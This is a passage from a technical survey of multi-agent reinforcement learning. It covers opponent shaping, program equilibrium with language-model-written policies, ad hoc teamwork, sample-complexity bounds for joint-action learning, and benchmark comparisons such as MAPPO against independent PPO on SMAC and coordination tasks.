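Researchers had blamed LOLA's false assumption for another flaw, its tendency to move away from *stable fixed points*, where ordinary learners would settle. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can have the same flaw. *LOQA* (2024) describes a different remedy, stable opponent shaping, which mixes LOLA with a steadier look-ahead method and has convergence guarantees. According to Willi and colleagues, though, stable opponent shaping still makes inconsistent assumptions about the partner. COLA needs the partner's payoffs, parameters and gradients, which a partner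 outside the designer's control is unlikely to share.

### Reading the partner's program

Agents would not have to guess what the others will do if they could read one another's policies before acting, but this is impractical when the policies are neural networks. A policy may have millions of parameters, and reordering a network's hidden units changes the parameters without changing the behaviour. A network that takes in its partner's parameters also has to be larger than its partner, so if each agent read the other's parameters, both networks would have to keep growing.

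Lin and colleagues write policies as program code instead. They build on *program equilibrium*, an idea from game theory in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself makes mutual cooperation stable. FairBot, a less brittle program, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both proofs exist despite the apparent circularity, so both cooperate.

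Proving things about arbitrary programs is impossible in general, so Lin and colleagues use a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to interpret them approximately. The agents take turns, and on each turn the model receives the partner's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using error messages and the results of trial games. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented work on games with open source code at NeurIPS 2025, with first using language models this way.

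The method reached the best joint action in the climbing game, the penalty game and an easier coordination game almost immediately, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Agents that respond in turn can't move from a payoff of 7 to 11 in the climbing game, so either the pair started near the best joint action or the model picked it for some other reason. The model may have recognized the game, since the prompts depend on the game as well as on the partner's code, and the climbing game is well known.

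In a foraging task where the two agents had to load each item together, performance fluctuated widely and fell in the later stages. Some episodes came close to the best known score of about 0.55, but the average did not stay at that level. The procedure returned the programs from the 16th step because they had scored highest.

### Unfamiliar partners

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the study of agents that must cooperate, without any prior agreement, with partners whose code they can't see and with whom they haven't trained. This cooperation is hard because agents that learn together settle on conventions that outsiders don't share. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier findings that agents can win every game with their training partners but none with new ones.

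A partner model can hurt performance if the new partner is unlike any in the training data. Suppose the first box robot has only met partners who lift at a constant rate, and its new partner strictly alternates between lifting and waiting. The robot estimates $p$ at 0.5, lifts every time and averages 0.25 per round. It could have averaged 0.5 if it had recognised the pattern.

The usual precaution is to train with many different partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) lists several variants, including populations chosen for diversity, randomised environments and explicit inference about the partner. In *PADiff*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to collapse into one dominant way of cooperating even when several would work. Their agent's policy is a diffusion model, which can represent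 several ways of cooperating, and they feed predictions about the teammates into its denoising steps.

It is less clear whether agents need explicit models of their partners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* compared plain independent PPO with a more complex scheme that trained agents with a rotating set of partners. Independent PPO worked about as well with new teammates. Neither method modelled its partners explicitly, so the result isn't evidence against partner models. But it does show that an agent can sometimes work with strangers without having learned anything specific about them, at least in the one domain tested. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) examines the same question in language models, which have to work together in ordinary language with no shared training or agreed protocol.

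## How much data joint-action learning needs

Forecasting a partner's action only helps an agent that knows what the resulting joint action leads to. Someone has to try the joint actions to find out, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the team. With five actions per agent, the counts for a single state are:

| Agents | Joint actions | Separate action values for independent learners |
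|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |

At 1,000 steps per second, ten agents with five actions each would need 2.7 hours to try every joint action once in one state, and 113 days to do so in 1,000 states. If outcomes are random, the agents must try each joint action many times in each state.

### What a joint model costs

Theorists usually ask how much experience agents need to find an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, where no agent can gain more than ε in expected return by changing only its own policy. Below, $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $A_i$ is the number of actions available to agent $i$. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

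The most direct method uses a simulator that can start from any state and joint action. It samples every combination equally often, estimates the joint transition function from the results, and computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per combination are enough. Each of the $H$ steps may have its own transition function, so the total is

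$$\frac{H^4\,S\,\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Agents without such a simulator have to reach each state by playing. For this setting, *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu et al., 2020) proves an upper bound of $H^3 S A_1 A_2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for two players with opposed interests, and $H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ for larger groups with any rewards. The best lower bound for two players, below which no method can succeed in every game, has $A_1 + A_2$ in place of $A_1 A_2$.

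A joint model can offset some of this data requirement if the task changes. In the two-player setting, the same researchers showed that one set of exploratory episodes can be used for many games with the same transitions but different rewards. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of games, so preparing for 1,000 reward functions takes about three times as much data as preparing for ten.

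### V-learning

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, removed the product by having each agent treat all the others as a single adversary. An agent sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards. It stores one value per state and step, $V_h(s)$, and no values for joint actions. At each step it does three things:

1. It draws an action from its current policy for that state and step, and observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
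2. It updates the value of the state, where $t$ counts the visits so far and $\beta_t$ is a bonus that encourages exploration and shrinks with $t$:
$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\,[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\,], \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}$$
3. It passes the outcome to an *adversarial bandit* algorithm, which adjusts the policy for that state and step.

With ten steps per episode, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average, so the value follows the partners' recent behaviour.

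An adversarial bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few actions while an opponent may change the loss from each action every round. Over time, it does nearly as well as the best single action in hindsight. A common version divides the loss from the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If a robot lifts with probability 0.2 and loses 0.3, the algorithm records a loss of 1.5 for lifting and 0 for waiting. Averaged over the robot's random choices, the recorded loss for lifting is 0.3, which is the true loss. The algorithm then makes actions with lower total recorded losses more likely. This procedure does not require the robot's partners to stay the same.

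The resulting bound is $H^5 S \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For ten agents with five actions each, the factor for actions is 5 instead of 9,765,625, the number of joint actions. The case for avoiding joint actions is much weaker in small teams. For two agents, the joint model has the better bound whenever the smaller action count is below $H^2$, which is 100 in a ten-step task.

With a simulator, an algorithm called Q-FTRL uses $H^4 S \sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples. This total has a good dependence on $H$ and grows with the sum of the action counts, which Q-FTRL achieves by choosing which joint actions to sample as it learns. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound with the largest $A_i$ in place of the sum, and conjectures that some algorithm can match it.

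Recent theorems extend the saving to *robust* learning, where the policies must still work if the real transitions differ somewhat from the simulator's. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the largest $A_i$ but grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples rather than four times as many. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) covers state spaces too large for a table, if values are linear in a known set of features.

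### Which equilibrium the agents reach

V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium only when two players have exactly opposed interests. All Nash equilibria of such a game have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the players find. In other games, it finds a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint policy, possibly with shared randomness, from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a policy that ignores that randomness.

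For example, suppose the two box robots both lift when a shared coin shows heads and both wait when it shows tails. They earn 0.5 on average. If one robot kept following the coin, the other would average 0.25 by always lifting and −0.25 by always waiting, so neither can gain by changing its behavior alone. If both ignored the coin and always lifted, they would earn 1.

The agents in V-learning need a shared random seed because their final policy is a mixture of the policies they used during training, and the seed makes them all pick policies from the same past episodes. They have to receive the seed before acting but need no further communication.

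The data requirement is small because the goal is only to find an equilibrium. Suppose ten agents with five actions each make one decision, and they earn 1 for a single winning combination and 0 for all others. If at least two agents have the wrong action, no agent can raise the reward by changing its own action alone, so 9,765,584 of the 9,765,625 combinations are Nash equilibria with a reward of 0. Even agents that choose at random are within 0.000001 of an equilibrium before any learning. To find the winning combination, a team that never repeats a combination needs 4,882,813 tries on average, whatever method it uses. V-learning can find an equilibrium without an exponential number of samples, but no algorithm can do the same for the best joint action in every game.

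### Independent learners in potential games

In a *Markov potential game*, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly the same amount as that agent's return. Every fully cooperative task is a Markov potential game, with the team's return as the potential. Small improvements by individual agents therefore all increase the potential, which makes convergence easier to prove.

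*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) studies agents that each follow a natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in action probabilities instead of the change in parameters. If the steps are small enough, the agents' policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Ordinary policy gradients can converge very slowly.

*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proved that independent learners with exact gradients need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of states. If they have to estimate the gradients from experience, the bound is $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples, so it grows 100,000-fold when the target error is ten times smaller. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov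 Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of updates to $1/\varepsilon$ for natural gradients, which matches the single-agent rate, again assuming exact values.

These guarantees also cover teams that end up doing badly. Each box robot gains from lifting more often only if its partner lifts more than 25% of the time. If both start at 30%, they learn to lift, but if both start at 20%, they learn to wait and converge to a Nash equilibrium worth 0.

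*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) has a stronger result, that the number of updates needed to reach a nearly optimal team policy doesn't depend on the number of agents. But it assumes *gradient domination*, meaning the gap between the team's return and the best return is at most a constant times the size of the gradient. The box task violates this. When each robot lifts 25% of the time, the gradient is zero, yet they earn −0.125 on average instead of 1. The assumption therefore rules out poor policies with zero gradient, the kind of trap that makes coordination difficult.

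### Learning against others who keep changing

So far, every agent has followed the designer's algorithm. An agent that controls only itself may face others who change in any way they like, and theorists measure its success by regret, as Radanovic and colleagues did. Regret depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. The best fixed policy in hindsight is to play paper throughout, which wins half the games and draws the rest. The *minimax value*, the most a player can guarantee against any opponent, is only 0.

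| What the learner sees besides states and its own rewards | Benchmark | Regret over $K$ episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Minimax value | About $\sqrt{K}$ is possible |
| Nothing | Best fixed policy | Can be exponential in $H$ |
| The opponent's actions | Best fixed policy | Can be exponential in $H$ |
| The opponent's policy, after each episode | Best fixed policy that uses only the current state | About $\sqrt{K}$ is possible |
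| The opponent's policy, after each episode | Best fixed policy that may use the whole history | About $\sqrt{K}$ if the opponent has few policies; otherwise can be exponential |

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved the result in the second row using a game that works like a combination lock. At each step the learner is in one of two states and chooses one of two actions, and it earns a reward only if all $H$ choices are right. The correct policy never changes, but the opponent randomly relabels the states in every episode, so the states the learner visits don't reveal which choices were right, and it has to guess the whole combination. With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, and regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$ until $K$ is on the order of a million.

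Seeing the opponent's actions would reveal the relabelling, but Liu, Wang and Jin found another construction that is hard even when the learner sees them. The opponent picks one of $H$ policies at random before each episode, and its actions determine the next state. The learner in effect faces an environment with a hidden setting that changes every episode, and learning to act well in such environments can take exponentially many episodes. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can estimate how its own other policies would have done in that episode, which removes the obstacle in the fourth row. The computation can still be intractable, even if the learner knows the joint transition function.

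A learner can achieve sublinear regret against the minimax value without seeing the opponent's actions. Tian and colleagues did this with a version of V-learning that gives recent episodes more weight. Their regret over $K$ episodes is about $K^{2/3}$ and doesn't depend on how many actions the opponents have. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, improved this to about $\sqrt{LK}$ for an opponent that switches policy $L$ times.

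The worst case is difficult because value estimates lag behind changes in the opponent's play. Suppose a state's loss is 0 in each of the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of the loss reaches only 0.01 by the end. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimates add up to about 50, while the true loss is 10,000. As with fictitious play, a shorter memory reduces the lag but adds noise.

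*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) achieves regret of about $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes against any opponent. To cut average regret per episode tenfold, the learner needs 100 times as many episodes, rather than 1,000 times as many at the old rate. The algorithm isn't practical, because it keeps a weight for every candidate table of values, and there can be about $10^{40}$ tables with ten states, ten steps and 1,000 episodes. Liu, Luo and colleagues also write that low regret against the best fixed policy is well established when the opponent's actions are visible. This claim conflicts with Liu, Wang and Jin's lower bound, and the earlier positive results they cite use the minimax value as their benchmark.

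The minimax value is a poor target for an agent meant to cooperate. The first box robot can secure −0.125 per round by lifting a quarter of the time, whatever its partner does. If the partner always lifts, the robot could earn 1 per round, yet it would have no regret by this measure if it kept lifting only a quarter of the time. Both 2026 papers use a stricter benchmark, which considers only the policies that the opponent actually played. This benchmark is 1 if the partner always lifts. But if the partner improves from lifting 20% of the time to 90%, the benchmark is −0.125, because it still includes the early policy.

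All these positive results assume that the learner sees the full state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) proves that if each player sees only its own observations and actions, even reaching the minimax value can take exponentially many episodes. This holds even when the opponent follows a fixed policy that the learner knows.

### Structure that reduces the cost

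The exponential bounds describe the worst case, and many real tasks have structure that makes them easier. Suppose ten agents with five actions each stand in a ring, and each agent's part of the next state depends only on its own action and its two neighbours' actions. A model then needs ten tables with 5³ = 125 action combinations each, for a total of 1,250 instead of 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. Coordination graphs similarly reduce the number of action values to learn.

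Even when dynamics are sparse, values may not be, because an effect can travel from neighbour to neighbour over many steps. In *Exploiting inter-agent coupling information for efficient reinforcement learning of cooperative LQR*, Syed and Bai (2025) studied a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They split each agent's action values exactly, according to which agents affect one another, and derived the conditions on the network of couplings under which this needs less data than learning centrally. In the worst case, it needs the same amount.

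Another option is to accept some error. In *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026), each agent learns only from its own neighbourhood. Part of the error bound comes from the distant states and rewards this leaves out, and more data from the same neighbourhood doesn't reduce that part. The approach suits tasks where influence fades with distance, such as traffic control across a city.

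When ten robots each choose whether to help lift a box, they have 1,024 possible joint actions, but if they are interchangeable and only the number of lifters matters, there are just 11 cases to learn. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) uses this kind of symmetry in large populations by sampling $k$ agents instead of considering all of them. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so sampling 100 agents instead of 25 halves it. As in V-learning, the guarantee is only for an approximate equilibrium.

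## What benchmark comparisons show

Researchers usually choose between methods by running them on the same tasks. This comparison tests joint-action modelling only if the methods differ in whether they learn from the other agents' actions. Many of the methods compared don't differ in this way, including the two in the field's best-known dispute.

| Comparison | What the first method adds | Does it test joint-action modelling? |
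|---|---|---|
| MAPPO and independent PPO | A critic that sees shared information | No |
| VDN and independent Q-learning | A team value for the joint action, built as a sum | Yes, in a restricted form |
| QMIX and independent Q-learning | A more flexible team value, plus the state | Partly |
| COMA and MAA2C | A critic that takes in every agent's action, plus COMA's baseline | Mostly |
| MADDPG and independent PPO | A critic that takes in all observations and actions, plus a different learning algorithm | Weakly |

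MAA2C (multi-agent advantage actor-critic) resembles MAPPO but has no clipping and uses each batch of data for only one update. Its independent counterpart is IA2C.

### Independent PPO and MAPPO

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) reported that independent PPO matched or beat leading centralised methods on several hard SMAC maps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2022) reported much better results for MAPPO. The table gives the median percentage of battles won after up to 10 million steps.

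| SMAC map | Independent PPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | Independent PPO, 2022 | MAPPO, 2022 | QMIX, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60 | 8.95 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues took the 2020 MAPPO figures from an early version of the other group's paper, while adjusting their own method's settings for each map. But they also gave their own agents a critic that saw the full state, and the agents did substantially worse on several hard maps. Without clipped policy updates, the agents did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate instead didn't help as much as clipping did.

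Yu and colleagues ran each method six times per map and tried as many settings for QMIX as for the PPO methods. The win rates of MAPPO and independent PPO were within 4 percentage points of each other on 22 of 23 maps. The exception was a battle of 27 marines against 30, which MAPPO won 93.8% of the time and independent PPO 69.5%.

A 2024 reanalysis, *Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, traced the poor early results to the critic's input. PPO judges an action by its advantage, which in the simplest version is

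$$\hat A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The original MAPPO critic took in only the shared state, so every agent received the same advantage at each step. A later version, MAPPO-FP (the 2022 column above), adds the agent's own features to the critic's input. Another adds a fixed random vector that identifies each agent. When the reanalysis reran the public code on five maps, the original MAPPO won 54% of battles on average, independent PPO 86%, MAPPO-FP 92% and the version with random vectors 94%. On the corridor map, the original won 3% and the other three at least 98%. The reanalysis doesn't give the number of runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

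Much of the dispute was about whether the critic could distinguish between agents. None of these critics takes the agents' current actions as input. The reward $r$ depends on the joint action, but the critics never learn what a different joint action would have earned.

The clearest evidence that shared information helps comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic also receives those hidden cards as input. In Yu and colleagues' tests, MAPPO scored 23.9 out of 25 with two players, against 24.0 for independent PPO, but with five players it scored 23.0 against 20.8. The benefit also depends on the algorithm. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested a joint critic with unfamiliar teammates in a battle of eight marines against nine. The critic improved the results of one algorithm, POAM, but made no significant difference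 to another, MAT.

One of Yu and colleagues' comparisons tests an independent learner against QMIX, which estimates the value of joint actions. In their football tasks, every player's observation describes the whole state, so MAPPO and independent PPO are the same method. That method succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts, depending on the scenario, while QMIX succeeded in 3% to 16% with the same number of steps. This is only weak evidence against estimating joint values, because PPO and Q-learning differ in many other ways.

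### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) is a broader comparison that includes COMA and MADDPG, whose critics do take actions as input. The researchers tuned each algorithm on one task per environment and then ran it five times on every task. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience trained for ten times as many steps as those with a replay buffer. The table gives some of the average returns at each algorithm's best point in training.

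| Task | Independent Q-learning | VDN | Independent PPO | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game (best possible: 275) | 195 | 175 | 175 | 185 | 175 | 175 |
| Penalty game, $k \le -25$ (best possible: 250) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SMAC, MMM2 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
| SMAC, 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 21.2 | 19.0 | 19.4 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 18.2 |
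| Foraging, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 0.7 | 0.8 | 31.8 | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 |

The two matrix games are the most direct test because only the combination of actions matters in them. Each episode repeats the game 25 times. In the penalty game, all nine algorithms earned about 2 per round at every penalty of 25 or more, which means they settled on the safe middle action. COMA and MADDPG did no better than the rest, which fits the theory that policies trained with a joint critic still average over their partners' behaviour.

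Judging by the averages and their spreads in the climbing game, two of the five independent Q-learning runs found the pair of actions worth 11. One run each of VDN, QMIX and COMA also found it, and no run of the other five algorithms did. The difference between two successes and one is too small to rank the methods, but there's no sign of an advantage from joint values.

COMA scored below MAA2C on all 19 remaining tasks and beat IA2C on only one. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's counterfactual scores varied too much. They attributed MADDPG's weak results to the approximation it needs for discrete actions. Even if both explanations are right, a better-designed critic might still benefit from joint actions.

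VDN and independent Q-learning allow a cleaner comparison, since both use a replay buffer and train for the same length of time, and neither uses the state. VDN scored higher on 10 of the 19 tasks, lower on 7 and the same on 2. Its clearest gains were in two of the SMAC battles. Both methods barely learned anything in the three warehouse tasks, because robots earn a reward only after completing a delivery.

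MAPPO's lead over independent PPO in the warehouse grew with the number of robots. With two robots, MAPPO scored 21.2 and independent PPO 20.2. With four in the same space, they scored 49.4 and 31.8. As in Hanabi, the gain came from shared information. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots often block each other in narrow passages, where they can't see far ahead.

### Newer comparisons

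Several broad benchmarks have appeared since 2025. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven algorithms on fully cooperative tasks, with five runs each. Within each task, every algorithm had the same number of steps. The table shows average returns for four of the algorithms. Higher returns are better, including when they are negative.

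| Task | Agents | QMIX | QPLEX | COMA | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Pong | 2 | 200 | 198 | 1 | 13 |
| Foraging, 12 × 12 grid | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Foraging, 25 × 25 grid | 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Covering landmarks | 4 | −1,278 | −767 | −1,177 | −971 |
| Covering landmarks | 8 | −6,414 | −13,260 | −6,249 | −5,926 |
| Pressure plates | 4 | −211 | −652 | −4,392 | −136 |
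| Pressure plates | 6 | −3,462 | −5,184 | −12,360 | −494 |

Of the eleven algorithms, QPLEX scored highest when four agents had to cover landmarks and lowest when eight did. Value factorisation methods also did worse than others with larger teams in the foraging and pressure-plate tasks. But the larger foraging teams worked on larger grids, where food is harder to find with any method. The study includes no independent learners, so it can't show whether QPLEX's success in small teams depended on learning the value of joint actions. COMA was again among the weakest algorithms.

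*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares eight algorithms, including independent learners. The agents are radio links between vehicles, and each chooses a channel and a transmission power. Links that pick the same channel interfere with each other, so the best channel for one depends on what the others choose at that moment. The study tested the algorithms in teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents, with five runs each and separate tuning for each category of task. Independent PPO came close to MAPPO. Actor-critic methods beat value-based ones by up to 36.3 percentage points of normalised return, and the advantage grew in larger networks.

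This looks like a task where joint values should help, but the only joint-value methods the study tested were VDN and QMIX, which can't represent a channel that is good when free and bad when taken. The study left out MADDPG, and none of the critics it tested takes the joint action as input. The actor-critic methods also had nearly seven times as many steps, although Wang and colleagues chose these budgets so that every method could approach stable performance.

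*VolleyBots* (2025) tests drones on volleyball, which requires them to coordinate their movements precisely. MAPPO, HAPPO and the Multi-Agent Transformer completed all three cooperative tasks, while QMIX and MADDPG failed. HAPPO and the transformer account for other agents' actions, but they performed about as well as MAPPO, which does not. The failures of QMIX and MADDPG probably have more to do with learning from old experience, since methods that do this also struggled when a single drone was learning.

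Results on SMACv2 come mostly from comparisons between centralised methods. Tao and colleagues found that their multi-round method won about as many battles as QMIX, because SMACv2 keeps SMAC's reward design and therefore its nearly monotonic payoffs. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that S2Q, which tracks good alternatives to the current best joint action, beat the other methods on every SMACv2 scenario tested. In *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026), a world model with communication helped on the original SMAC but not in short training runs on SMACv2. These results show that the choice of centralised method can matter on SMACv2, but not whether any of these methods needs joint actions to beat an independent learner.

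### Whether the tasks require coordination

A tie between joint and independent methods is unsurprising if agents can succeed without coordinating their actions. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues inferred from their results that relative overgeneralisation is not an obstacle in SMAC, although it did affect independent PPO in a stag hunt with a penalty of 2. They suggest that a SMAC battle turns one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. For example, a unit that doesn't join an attack at one step can usually join at the next.

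Teammates' actions still affect what happens next. *MA-JEPA* points out that an agent's own attack is generally not enough to predict whether an enemy survives. Joint actions can therefore help a world model make predictions even if teammates' actions make little difference to which action is best for the agent.

On many of the original SMAC maps, a policy given only the time step, with no information about allies or enemies, still won a fair number of battles. A fixed sequence of moves can work when every battle starts the same way, so *SMACv2* (2022) randomizes the starts.

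*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios, including some from SMAX and MaBrax, which are versions of SMAC and multi-agent MuJoCo that run fast on graphics processors. The agents were trained with independent PPO and MAPPO, ten times each. Memory improved returns in 16 scenarios, including all 12 SMAX maps but none of the 16 layouts of Overcooked, a cooking game. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) likewise argues that many common benchmarks don't require agents to reason over time.

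Tessera and colleagues also measured how much one agent's action reveals about another's action at the same step, beyond what their current observations explain:

$$I(A^i_t;\,A^j_t\;|\;O^i_t,\,O^j_t)$$

They found such coupling in 24 of the 37 scenarios, but in none of the three SMACv2-style maps. The criterion was lenient, because the value only had to exceed the shuffled-data average for one agent under one training method. The absence of coupling on those three maps is therefore stronger evidence than its presence elsewhere.

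Joint actions can still matter when the value is zero. If both box robots always lift, neither action varies, so knowing one gives no information about the other, even though the box rises only because they lift together.

*Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) avoids this problem by checking the tasks. Agents must reach exits on a grid crossed by lasers. A laser kills any agent of a different colour, but an agent of the same colour can stand in the beam and block it for a teammate. Blocking earns no reward. A logic solver sorts random layouts into those the team can finish without blocking and those it can't.

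Five algorithms were trained with two agents on 500 layouts of each kind, in 16 runs of a million steps each, then tested on 500 new layouts.

| Algorithm | Both exit, cooperation optional | Both exit, cooperation required | Only one exits, cooperation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent DQN | 68.6% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| VDN | 75.7% | 0.1% | 45.2% |
| QMIX | 55.1% | 0.1% | 38.4% |
| Independent PPO | 73.0% | 0.2% | 82.9% |
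| MAPPO | 78.8% | 0.2% | 86.7% |

VDN beat independent DQN by 7 points on layouts where cooperation was optional. Better cooperation can't explain much of that lead, because only 161 of 178,353 successes on those layouts involved any blocking, across all the training-set sizes tested. VDN, QMIX and the independent learners all failed on layouts that required cooperation.

A second experiment with three agents, 30 runs and larger grids gave similar results. VDN got the most agents out and QMIX the fewest, but teams completed the task in only 332 of 15.75 million evaluation episodes across training and new layouts. Molinghen and colleagues can't tell whether the agents needed more training, better exploration or a better way to credit the blocker. They didn't test COMA or MADDPG, so critics that take joint actions as input remain untested on these layouts.

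### Seeds, tuning and reporting

Many of these comparisons use five runs per method. With five matched pairs of runs, an exact two-sided signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins every time. Results on hard tasks also vary widely between runs. In the battle against eight zealots, the results of Yu and colleagues' independent PPO agents had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, far more than the 4-point difference from MAPPO.

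Tuning can unintentionally favour a method. Molinghen and colleagues tuned their algorithms to get as many agents as possible to an exit, since complete successes were too rare to guide the search. This rewards settings where one agent exits and leaves the other behind. Papadopoulos and colleagues did little tuning and mostly used default or published settings, which may suit some algorithms better than others.

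Results also depend on when researchers measure performance. Papoudakis and colleagues evaluated each algorithm 41 times during training and reported the evaluation with the highest average, which favors algorithms whose scores fluctuate. Wang and colleagues also picked the best evaluation, but then retested the chosen policies on 100 new arrangements of vehicles.

Comparing methods only with one another can hide a failure to learn. Atif and colleagues, whose predator-prey results changed with a tie-breaking rule, point out that a leading evaluation protocol by Gorsane and colleagues includes no comparison with random play. It also doesn't check how much of the task the agents have explored.

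### Task features that go with a benefit

The evidence that learning joint-action values helps is strongest for tasks that penalize mismatched actions, but only for methods that use those values to choose actions or to correct the individual values. QPLEX, coordination graphs and Tao and colleagues' multi-round method all did well on such tasks when simpler methods failed. COMA and MADDPG put joint actions into a critic, which was not enough to solve the penalty game. Most of this evidence comes from small games that researchers built to expose the problem, and some independent learners with optimistic rules also solve these games.

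The evidence is mixed on whether accounting for joint actions helps when agents are tightly physically coupled. Joint information clearly improved predictions for two robot hands, but the success of HAPPO and HATRPO on simulated robots may be partly due to their use of separate policies. In drone volleyball, methods that account for other agents' actions only matched MAPPO.

The effects of hidden information are easy to confuse with those of coupling between agents' actions. In Hanabi and the four-robot warehouse, agents benefited from a critic that had access to information they lacked, without any model of joint actions.

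There is moderate evidence that learning the effect of joint actions works better in small teams. QPLEX fell from first to last place when the team grew from four to eight agents, which fits the theory that the number of joint actions soon outgrows the available data. The predator-prey study found a similar limit with only two predators once the grid was larger. Performance probably depends on how many of the relevant joint actions the agents can try, which is only partly determined by team size.

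Small teams may also benefit less from information about teammates. In MARIE's world model, this information was most useful in the larger teams, where joint actions are hardest to learn.
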